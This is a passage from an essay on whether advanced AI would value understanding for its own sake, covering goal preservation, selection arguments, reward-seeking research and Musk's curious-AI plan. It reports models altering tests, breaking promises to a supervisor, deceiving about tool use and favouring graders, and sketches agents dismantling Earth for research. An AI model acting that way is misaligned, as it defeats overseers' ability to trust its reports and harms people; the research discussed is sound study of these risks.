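The second survey is worth nothing on its own. If it agrees with the first, the agent digs where it already planned to, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and either site is as good as the other. With a third survey, the agent can switch sites if the second and third both disagree with the first, so two more surveys together are worth 9.6 units. An information-seeking agent would gain from the second survey even if there could be no third.

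After a perfect survey, the information-seeker would turn to other questions, such as how the titanium got there. The titanium agent would study that question only if the answer might help it find more titanium.

A discovery that nobody could have predicted is harder to value. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who investigates an odd patch of ground for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. They argue that a machine that only calculated could make such discoveries too, by looking at past cases in which idle investigation led to something valuable and adopting a policy based on them. For example, if one odd patch in 1,000 hides something worth 500 units, checking a patch is worth 0.5 units on average, so the machine should check whenever the resources needed are worth less than that.

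Such a policy could work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. People were once satisfied to explain lightning as Thor throwing bolts, and students are now often bored by the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

But a beginner has no past cases to work from. Another commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* accepts that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks "how do you get there?" Curiosity drives help a learning system improve through play, so the commenter expects powerful minds to have them by default. This is a better argument than the original one, and designers already reward some systems for exploring. But it concerns how machines learn before they can plan well, and doesn't show whether they keep the drive once they can do without it. Some machines may not need the drive even at the start,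 because they can learn from records of what humans found by exploring.

### Would an agent choose to become curious?

A self-improving agent that doesn't value discovery for its own sake could change itself to do so, but it probably wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why by describing an agent whose only terminal goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. When someone suggests that it redesign itself to pursue happiness, the agent correctly predicts that its new self would be happy and would never want to change back. It also predicts that its new self would spend some resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it refuses.

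The same reasoning applies to curiosity. Suppose the agent expects to make 1,000 cubes if it stays as it is, or 900 cubes and many discoveries if it comes to love discovery. Its present utility function counts only cubes, so it chooses to stay as it is. A version that loved discovery would value the discoveries too, but the present version makes the decision.

People reason this way too. Most of us would refuse a pill that made us care about titanium cubes above all else, even if we knew we would be glad of it afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a drug that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening the car door is a useful step in going to buy groceries, but enjoying it would not make anyone better at buying them, and too much enjoyment might keep someone from ever getting into the car.

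The refusal depends on the agent already being good at judging what is worth learning. If it were bad at this, a love of discovery might lead it to make 1,200 cubes, and it would accept the change to get them. People do something similar when they try to learn to enjoy exercise. The agent would end up with knowledge as a terminal goal because knowledge had once been a useful means. But such a change becomes less useful as an agent gets better at planning, so a superintelligence would have little reason to try it.

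Loosemore thinks an agent's understanding of itself can override its built-in motives. He sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and he would have switched off his anger permanently if he could. He said this wish came from "pure self-knowledge" and not from another motive. But a man who cared nothing for his son could understand his own anger just as well and leave it switched on. It seems more likely that Loosemore's wish came from his love for his son, and that he learned from self-knowledge what was getting in the way.

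Loosemore then imagined an AI that reads its own blueprint and finds that curiosity is its only motive. It realises that it could build itself to enjoy anything, including making paperclips, and has to decide what to enjoy. He expected it to lean slightly towards compassion for sentient beings, because most other choices would risk wiping them out. But he also described it as having "no criteria either way", which would leave it as unable to choose as an agent that starts with no goals. If he is right about its choice, his example counts against the idea that self-improving minds settle on understanding, because the AI decides that curiosity alone isn't enough.

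### If training leaves a love of knowledge behind

An agent might also come to value knowledge for its own sake without choosing to. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". They add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth investigating.

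With this concession, one can no longer claim that a trained machine must value knowledge only as a means. Goal preservation then gives an agent that already loves discovery a reason to protect that love. Suppose an agent values one discovery as much as one cube and expects to produce 900 cubes and 200 discoveries, for a total of 1,100. If it replaced its curiosity with a more efficient calculation, it would produce 1,000 cubes but only 50 discoveries, for a total of 1,050, so it would keep its curiosity.

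Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many AIs with a curiosity drive would replace it with such a calculation, which would not waste time on useless puzzle games. They may be right about an AI that treats its curiosity as a habit, much as a person can have an urge to check their phone without valuing it. An AI that valued discovery itself would lose something by switching. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they expect the AI to switch only if it doesn't prefer its old way of investigating.

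Training might give an AI a love of knowledge without making it devoted to understanding, because that love would probably be one goal among many. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI with 200 goals, including a taste for code that uses memory elegantly. Training instilled that taste because it was once useful for something else. An AI might also love something slightly different from knowledge. If its designers rewarded it for being surprised, for instance, it might enjoy a television showing static as much as a new theory of physics. Which goals current training methods instil is an empirical question.

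### Land's argument from competition

The philosopher Nick Land claims that all terminal goals arise in this way, each starting as a means to something else and then outgrowing it. In a blog post quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he begins with the drives that Omohundro expected almost any goal to produce, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. Land holds that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". He thinks the most important is the drive to become more intelligent, and that a machine with this goal will beat any machine that serves an outside purpose.

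Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible but says the belief that nobody will find purposes outside nature rests on faith. Human curiosity fits Land's account well, but evolution also gave people a taste for sugar, love for their children and a sense of humour. It seems to produce many terminal goals, most of which have little to do with becoming more intelligent.

Land's claim is also about what nature has produced so far. Bostrom points out that an AI's motives could be much less like ours than a space alien's. An AI need not have evolved, but the alien presumably would have, so it would not be surprising if the alien cared about food, air or temperature.

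*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, gives a more careful version of Land's argument. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that a superintelligence might not care about people, but denies that we should expect a machine to keep such a simple goal once it reflects on itself, improves itself and competes with others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the related complaint that people defend the claim that any goal is possible and then write as if intelligence and motivation had almost no relationship in practice. The complaint is fair, because we cannot infer which agents would win a competition from a thesis about which agents are possible.

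The argument in lumpenspace's essay runs roughly as follows:

1. Self-improving machines will compete with one another.
2. A claw or a shell helps an animal in one environment, but intelligence helps in all of them.
3. An agent with a narrow goal has extra costs. As its picture of the world changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive.
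4. So agents that aim directly at greater intelligence will tend to win.

Humans provide some support for the idea that goals broaden as minds grow. An alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider, lumpenspace writes, would not conclude that humans only wanted to hoard calories and find mates. An urge to explore the next valley seems to have grown into a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe. But lumpenspace also mentions people who ruin their lives over chess, a very narrow goal. Human goals have spread in many directions, only some of them towards understanding the world.

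### Does competition reward goals or behaviour?

Competition can only reward what agents do, and agents with different goals can do the same things. In an example from Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, even though we would only want the money. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips could work out how to become more intelligent, and might do so as well as an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake.

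Suppose that three agents start with equal resources and double whatever they reinvest each year:

- The first wants greater intelligence and reinvests everything.
- The second wants paperclips and turns 1 per cent of its resources into paperclips every year. After 100 years it has about 37 per cent as much as the first agent, and after 500 years it has less than 1 per cent.
- The third wants paperclips but is willing to wait. It reinvests everything until it has no more competitors to worry about, so it keeps up with the first agent.

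Competition removes the agent that makes paperclips too early. It gives the agent that wants intelligence no advantage over the patient one.

Lumpenspace accepts that agents can investigate things and gather resources without having these as terminal goals, but replies that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up as its ideas change. The effort of keeping track of paperclips would matter here, but the patient agent may be able to avoid most of it by storing its description of a paperclip and leaving the difficult cases until it starts making paperclips. An agent that wants intelligence or knowledge also has to decide what counts as success, which can be just as difficult. For example, the designers of the information-seeking agent had to choose a list of hypotheses before the agent could measure what it had learned.

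Competition could even select against agents that have knowledge as a terminal goal. An agent that values understanding for its own sake will spend some of its resources on questions that bring it no advantage, such as the family tree of an extinct beetle. If this takes up 1 per cent of its resources each year, it will fall behind as fast as the agent that makes paperclips too early. Selection would favour agents that study only what helps them win. lumpenspace expects the winner to want to be more capable, but it could be very capable without caring about questions that bring it no advantage.

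*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* starts from the same pressure but concludes that the goal that survives is to go on existing, with intelligence mattering only when it helps an AI do so. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, because some small disturbance will eventually upset either one. It argues that an AI that stopped wasting effort on paperclips would become "much better at existing than the other AIs" and eventually displace them.

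Understanding might not always help. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay points out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their environments. If small programs could replicate using almost no resources and copy useful parts from their rivals, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few brilliant ones. In response, lumpenspace argues that ants are not competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This may be true of ants, but the commenter's programs would adapt much faster.

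### An agent with no rivals

The selection argument also depends on continued competition. One agent might gain a large enough advantage to stop all others from catching up, and could then keep whatever goal it had. The essay calls this possibility "the real crux". lumpenspace answers that even an agent that had defeated all its rivals would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and keep its descendants under control, which would take a great deal of intelligence.

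That is a good reason to expect the agent to stay intelligent. But if it values intelligence only as a means, no rival remains to outcompete it for that reason. The answer therefore depends again on the argument from need, which shows only that intelligence and knowledge would be useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe what such a winner might do. A superintelligence with a billion galaxies at its disposal wants to eat tasty cheesecake, but it cannot calculate in advance which kind is best. It spends its first million years, and the resources of an entire galaxy, trying every plausible kind without repeating one. During that time, it would look to an observer like a tireless researcher. When it no longer expects any noticeable improvement, it turns the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that until the end of time.

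The example suggests that to tell whether an agent values understanding for its own sake, we would have to watch what it does when learning more no longer helps it with anything else. The evidence that lumpenspace offers to accept is less direct, and includes self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards gaining more options in general, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence. These are reasonable tests of the selection argument. But if a system kept making itself more intelligent, that would not show that it valued understanding for its own sake, because the cheesecake eater would do the same.

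### Does intelligence require a commitment to truth?

Land has another argument that does not depend on competition. In a thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want anyone to die. Land changes the pill so that it makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent and may change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land argues that refusing this pill would mean trusting something else over intelligence to work out what to do, and that no thinking agent can consistently defend that.

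An agent can decide whether to take such a pill without knowing exactly how the pill would change it. Suppose the titanium agent expects to make 1,000 cubes without the pill. With it, the agent expects to make 5,000 if its goal survives and none if it doesn't. It should take the pill if its goal has more than a 20 per cent chance of surviving. So an agent might knowingly risk its terminal goal. But the titanium agent would do so to make more cubes, and if its goal didn't survive, the new one could be anything. Like Gandhi, it could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent.

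Other writers argue that intelligence involves valuing truth from the beginning. Tanko (2026), in *ASI motives and the ontonormative goods*, holds that any superintelligence would share humanity's attachment to the good, the true and the beautiful, though he doesn't claim that this would make it safe. He argues that a superintelligence has to perceive the world accurately for its actions to have the effects it wants, so it "needs to value the true". He thinks it would also value beauty, because beautiful theories tend to be simple and to apply widely.

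A commenter asked how these values differed from instrumental goals, and Tanko agreed that his reasoning could be put in those terms. This removes most of the disagreement about truth, since Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligence to want accurate beliefs as a means to its other goals. Tanko maintains that goodness would become more than a means, but he doesn't argue separately that truth would too.

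*The Superwisdom Thesis* makes the much stronger claim that a self-improving system could not keep an arbitrary goal that conflicted with the objective values it recognised. To improve itself, a system must be able to recognise that one design is better than another, and the essay treats this as the ability to recognise objective value. For example, the hexagons in a honeycomb divide a surface into equal cells using very little wall, and the essay argues that a mind able to see this efficiency would also see what is better in ethics.

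But whether a design is better depends on what someone wants from it. Hexagonal cells need about 7 per cent less wall than square ones of the same area, which helps a bee that has to make the wax. A builder who charged by the metre of wall would prefer triangles, even with a perfect understanding of the geometry. A self-improving agent has to rank possible versions of itself, but it can rank them by how many titanium cubes each would make.

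*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* takes a more modest position. It presents the case for arbitrary terminal goals as strong, but questions whether the way an agent pursues its goal can be equally arbitrary. This seems right about truth, since an agent that ignores the evidence will make bad plans whatever it wants. However, the need to respect evidence limits how an agent answers its questions without determining which questions it asks. The titanium agent could be accurate about where the titanium is while having no interest in how the rocks around it formed, and it could still lie to a rival about which site to dig.

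## What do AI systems trained by reward turn out to pursue?

Developers don't write a terminal goal into a language model, as the titanium example does for its agent. They train the model by reward and then have to work out from its behaviour what, if anything, it pursues. A model might pursue the reward itself, the tasks that earned the reward, or knowledge, which is useful for almost any task.

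### Why reward need not become the goal

During training, reward changes the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it acts. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misunderstand what reward does when they expect a very capable system trained by reward to make reward its goal, as many once did.

Suppose a robot that comes across rubbish picks it up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is one of these settings. A simple training method called REINFORCE responds to each rewarded pick-up by changing θ:

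change in θ = step size × reward × (1 − p)

If θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, p rises to 0.62 after one pick-up and to 0.71 after a second. The reward appears only in the rule for changing θ, so the robot doesn't have to observe it, predict it or know what it is. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and the groove here is a tendency to pick up rubbish.

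Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. If a robot trained to clean up rubbish learned that its reward came from a button a person presses, a reward optimizer in its place would press the button itself. Turner expected the robot to leave the button alone, because training had strengthened its thoughts about rubbish and not thoughts about reward. A clever robot would also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning up. Omohundro's chess machine refuses to raise its own count of wins for much the same reason.

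Some people object that training selects systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner answered that this need not make the systems want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without making people want it. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching the one red object in a room, training favours liking red objects as much as liking reward.

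Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but the proofs require far more exploration than a real agent could survive. Turner pointed out that if such proofs applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine rewarding enough would end up crossing the world to get it.

Turner did not rule out reward-seeking. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too. He expected capable agents to have some desire for reward, but to want other things more.

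### When reward can become the goal

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free" methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. By contrast, a planner that predicts how much reward each plan would bring and chooses the plan with the highest prediction aims at reward by design. Turner accepted that AIXI does this, but doubted that real training produces anything like AIXI. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods.

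A planner also has to know where its reward comes from. If the robot predicts 1 point for each piece of rubbish and 10 for pressing the button, it will press the button. But if it has only ever earned reward by tidying, it may predict no reward for the button and keep tidying. A planner that understands its own training is therefore more likely to pursue the reward itself.

Language models can have this understanding before reward training begins, because they first learn to predict huge amounts of text, some of it about AI, rewards and tests. A model can therefore reason early in its reward training about what the grader (the process that scores its work) will check. If this reasoning leads to a higher score, training can strengthen it, just as it strengthens the pizza eater's thought about reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case, and later accepted that it made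 reward-seeking more likely than he had supposed.

Training on many kinds of task may have the same effect. Asking what the grader wants helps a system both pick up rubbish and write sonnets, while a habit of picking up rubbish helps only with the first. Turner replied that varied training selects equally for doing each of the rewarded activities, so it doesn't guarantee a desire for reward.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains why good performance in training cannot show which motive a system has. In this model, a motive gains influence when the behaviour it produces earns reward. A coding system could score well because it wants reward. It could also want something in the distant future, such as paperclips, and expect that doing well in training will give it more influence over the future. Or it could have several narrower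 motives, such as passing tests and pleasing whoever reads the code. A system that wanted as much knowledge as possible could likewise earn reward now in order to learn more later.

A system that actually aims to write correct code might score slightly worse than one with any of these other goals, because some of the tests may contain errors, and a system that satisfies the faulty tests as well gets more reward.

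*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them. This omission matters because the idea that a self-improving mind would outgrow reward depends on what such a mind does when it reflects.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A system that aims at its grader's approval and one that aims at what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader approves of what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collaborated on the project.

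For each test, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of behaving, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what the authorities want, not how AI models behave, so they give the copies no AI behavior to imitate. If each copy then does what it believes the grader prefers, the original model was probably sensitive to its grader.

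The documents have to put the two authorities in conflict because, when the documents in earlier trials described only one authority's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

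They then tested checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise, and each figure is based on about 300 runs. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

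| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise in nearly 90 per cent of runs before it saw any documents, but it mostly stopped once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model trying only to finish the task would have broken its promise whatever the grader rewarded, and one that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken it more often when the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the late checkpoint was again much more sensitive to the grader than the early one.

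The same trend appeared in choices with no moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

When the late checkpoint gave up the coding task because it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it came close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But it was seeking a favourable judgement of its work and did not try to take control of the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and they mostly used short programming tasks.

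Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence that models represent their graders. In one example, a user asks an o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model satisfies the grader. Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in a newer model, Claude Fable 5. When researchers steered the model away from this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. As Turner argued, reward can shape a network that has no concept of reward, but some networks do represent their graders and act on that representation.

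### Does exploiting the score become a general habit?

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A coding model might change the tests that check its work. This does not show that the model pursues reward, because it may have learned only to make tests pass, or to repeat one trick without reasoning about the grader.

To find out whether the habit is broader than this, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to alter the tests. They compared each with its original model on a choice between two ways of writing the same piece of code. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

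The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so memorised tricks cannot easily explain the change. The models seem to have become more responsive to graders in general, although Kimi K2.5 only slightly. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster.

Learning to cheat for reward can also affect a model's honesty. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on programming tests during training. As training continued, it became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on open reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training.

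More training does not necessarily fix the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models into simple grid worlds designed to expose such failures. The models exploited flaws in their rewards, and further reinforcement learning did not correct this. One would expect this if exploiting the flaws still brings more reward than the intended behaviour.

### Do language models show anything like curiosity?

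The closest test of curiosity in language models is a potion-brewing game. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five models and 175 people played it. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions, guessed which ingredients to add and in what order, then learned whether the guess was right. A surprise test on all the recipes followed. The people received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes, so any effort they made to learn them was largely for its own sake.

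A two-ingredient potion had 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion had 24, so a player who tried them in order had enough turns to find all six. A player who wanted only to succeed could find one recipe and repeat it. An information-seeking agent would never do that, because the same guess always produced the same result.

People spread their choices almost evenly over the six potions. They succeeded on 40 per cent of turns during the game and got 64 per cent right in the final test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in the test, because they tended to repeat recipes they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people did and got nearly everything right in the test.

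The game measured which potions the players chose and what they learned, but not why. Gemini may have wanted to learn the recipes, or it may have inferred that a good player is supposed to learn them. GPT-5's repetition does not prove that it lacked curiosity, since it had very little time to reason. Its results dropped less in the test when Molinaro and colleagues asked it to think step by step. People were not ideal information-seekers either, as they kept practising recipes they had already learned.

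In another experiment, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose from each pair. The models preferred explaining concepts to giving advice about relationships, and they were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models.

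Nearly all the models' favourite questions were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions. The researchers created these by letting models write about whatever they liked, then composing questions that would produce similar answers. Llama 3.3 70B, itself one of the 20 models, labelled 84 per cent of the free essays contemplative, and the most common subjects were memory and attention.

Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models learned anything from the intellectual tasks they preferred. A model that explains a concept usually uses knowledge it already has. The behaviour most like curiosity came when models had free time and web access, which GPT 5.4 used to read astronomy news. This is only suggestive, because the researchers had told the models to do whatever they liked, and reading did not require them to give anything up.

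Preferences of this kind may also have little influence on what models do elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) worked out which outcomes each of seven models preferred, such as saving members of one species instead of another. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts, and promised that a sponsor would bring about a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who did not know the promised outcome favoured the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well, the judges favoured the resulting text 76.8 per cent of the time. A model's choice between two options is therefore weak evidence that it has a goal it will work for.

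Counting the questions models ask is even weaker evidence of what they pursue. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026), 17 to 28 per cent of the assistant's questions in four sets of conversations counted as curious because they explored reasons, assumptions or alternatives. People wrote the assistant's replies in one of those sets. Borah and colleagues make no claim about what goes on inside a model, and a question such as "What assumptions are you making?" may do more to help the user think than to satisfy the assistant. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) gives models an objective before measuring which information they treat as worth having, so it concerns knowledge as a means.

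### How to test for terminal curiosity

None of these experiments separates a desire to know from a desire to do well, but an experiment that made a model pay for facts could. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) used a similar method. Claude models could move between four rooms containing letters on different themes, such as the model's favourite subjects or coding problems, and in some sessions they had to pay coins to enter.

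A test of curiosity could let a model earn points on a task and trade some of them for facts about an invented world, which it could not already know. The model would be told which facts could help with the task. Invented documents like those Højmark and colleagues used could vary its beliefs about whether the grader favors curiosity. The facts would have to require enough points that a model would not choose them by default.

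| What the model pursues | Useful new fact | Useless new fact, grader likes curiosity | Useless new fact, grader dislikes curiosity | Useless text it already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the task | Buys | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The grader's approval | Buys | Buys | Refuses | Refuses |
| Knowledge | Buys | Buys | Buys | Refuses |
| Reading about the subject | Buys | Buys | Buys | Buys |

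The last column matters because a model might choose to read about astronomy whether or not it learns any. The researchers would also need to test the model before and after each purchase to confirm that it had learned something, since a string of random letters can be new to the model without teaching it anything about the invented world.

A model might still buy useless facts because facts are so often useful. Researchers could check for this by varying the chance that a fact will help. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a related method to test whether models value some situations as means to an end. They described situations that lead to good or bad outcomes with different probabilities, such as 70 and 20 per cent, and compared the value a model gave each situation with the value of its likely outcomes. The two matched more closely in more capable models.

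Suppose a model will give up at most 4 points for a fact with an 80 per cent chance of helping, 2 points for one with a 40 per cent chance, and none for a fact that cannot help. It values facts only as a means. If it would instead give up 5, 3 and 1 points, it is giving up 1 point each time for something other than usefulness. Terminal curiosity would be the best explanation if the model keeps doing this after getting many useless facts, regardless of what the grader rewards, and only for facts it does not already know.

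### A mixture of motives

The evidence so far fits a mixture of task-pursuit and reward-seeking better than either alone. A model that pursued only its task would not have abandoned its coding work to satisfy a grader that rewarded honesty, and one that sought only reward should have followed the grader much more consistently than the early o3 checkpoint did. Even in tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints chose their final action to satisfy the grader only about 40 per cent of the time.

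The mixture can also vary with the situation. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied by Anthropic researchers that pursued reward hacking when coding but behaved as intended in ordinary conversation. They expect more varied training to favour general motives, such as reward-seeking, over separate habits for different situations, because a general motive still works on new kinds of task. The o3 results are consistent with this, though they come from only one run.

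Gemini's exploration and GPT 5.4's interest in astronomy leave open the possibility that curiosity is also part of the mixture. But none of these experiments showed a model giving up reward or task success to learn something it had no use for.

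## Would an agent that wanted to understand the world be good for people?

Elon Musk, who in 2023 founded xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has proposed building a machine whose purpose is to understand the universe, and he expects it to be good for people. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes Musk's explanation from that summer. Musk thought a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not", just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

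Musk preferred curiosity to a moral code because someone would have to decide whose morality to program. He also feared that a machine with a definition of good could easily flip and pursue the opposite, which AI researchers call the Waluigi effect. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens often, and points out that curiosity would be no safer if it did. A curious machine that flipped would prefer boring things and might replace our cities with moon dust.

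Musk has kept to the idea since. In July 2026, he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* that the most important thing for AI safety is for an AI to be as truth-seeking and curious as possible, and that such an AI would "foster humanity". He sometimes adds beauty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Breaks His Silence on the Terminator Style Threats* quotes a post in which he gave Grok's goals as eternal curiosity about "the deeper truth" and an appreciation of beauty.

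### Musk's argument

Musk set out his reasoning most fully in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI cannot understand the universe unless it exists and is intelligent, so it will want intelligence to last and spread.
2. It will want many types of intelligence as well as a large amount.
3. It will be curious about everything, including what becomes of humanity.
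4. Eliminating humanity would gain it very few extra robots and would lose "the information associated with humanity".
5. So it will keep humanity and want to see it grow.

Musk said these were probabilities, not certainties, and this was the best goal he could think of. The first step is a case of instrumental convergence and gives the AI no particular reason to preserve human intelligence. Musk expects humans to end up with less than 1 per cent of all intelligence and doubts they will be in charge.

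The later steps depend on what the AI compares people with. Musk compared us with the rocks on Mars, but Patel pointed out that an AI could turn our atoms into something more interesting than we are. Musk replied that a slightly larger number of identical robots would not be very interesting, but Patel suggested that the AI could make a million varieties. Alexander asks whether sentient lizard-people might be more interesting than humans, at least to a machine that had already studied humans for a thousand years. To show that a curious AI would keep us, Musk would have to show that nothing else it could do with the same matter and energy would teach it more.

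Patel also pointed out that people try to understand the universe but do not spend time helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. This is true, but people protect chimpanzees partly out of sympathy, which a purely curious machine would lack. Curiosity has also led scientists to keep chimpanzees in laboratories and infect them with hepatitis.

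Musk has also used the chimpanzee comparison less hopefully. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would want to support humanity and see how it turned out. In the same conversation, according to TMTPost's Chinese translation (2026), he said that an AI a million times more intelligent than people probably would not care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. An AI could be curious about us without caring what happens to us, but then we would have only its curiosity to protect us.

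### What happens when the machine understands us?

Schmidhuber, who developed the theory of compression progress, made a similar prediction before Musk but did not expect the interest to last. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said AIs would be "super interested" in people until the AIs understood life and civilisation. Later they would be much more interested in other AIs, and move away from Earth because there is a billion times more sunlight in space. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared them to anyone who loses interest in something once they understand it.

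His own theory implies this, since a learner rewarded for compression progress gets no reward from a subject it has mastered. An information-seeking agent would also lose interest in a subject once it had nothing left to learn about it.

An information-seeking agent might stay interested in people because they keep doing new things. But if it understood politics well enough to give every candidate in an election the right chance of winning, it would learn no more from the result than from flipping a coin it already knew to be fair. The exception would be if its designers had chosen hypotheses that made each result count as knowledge. Whether the agent ever got bored with human history would therefore depend on which hypotheses they chose.

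Schmidhuber thinks that once AIs lost interest in people, people would be safe because the AIs would have no reason to bother with them. People are much smarter than frogs, he says, and there are still lots of frogs. But he admits that humans have accidentally exterminated many species, including some that nobody knew existed. He also says we should be afraid of others when they share our goals and we have to fight over them. By that reasoning, a machine that wants sunlight to power its computers could be a threat to farmers, who need sunlight for their crops.

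Sunlight in space gives such machines a reason to leave Earth, but they would start here, and some could stay. An agent that no longer found us interesting would spare us only if doing so didn't hinder its pursuit of knowledge, or if it also wanted something besides knowledge.

### What would it cost to spare people?

Spinoza observed that one mind can have knowledge without leaving less for another, which makes knowledge seem an unusually peaceful thing to want. But finding things out takes instruments, computers and energy. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. Alexander imagines such a superintelligence taking the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

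Musk answers that the Earth is too small to matter. We can test this with Schmidhuber's figure. Suppose an agent already collects the sunlight in space, and taking over the Earth would increase its energy by one part in a billion. If its research produces a trillion bits of information a year, the Earth's share would produce about 1,000 bits. The agent would learn more by leaving people where they are, as long as watching them taught it more than 1,000 bits a year.

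The agent could easily justify sparing people at first. To use invented numbers, if people taught it a billion bits in the first year, and the amount then halved every century, it would have a reason to spare them for about 2,000 years. After that, even one billionth of its energy would be worth more to it than they were. If the agent's interest in people keeps shrinking towards zero, it will eventually value them less than the energy it uses to spare them, however small that amount is.

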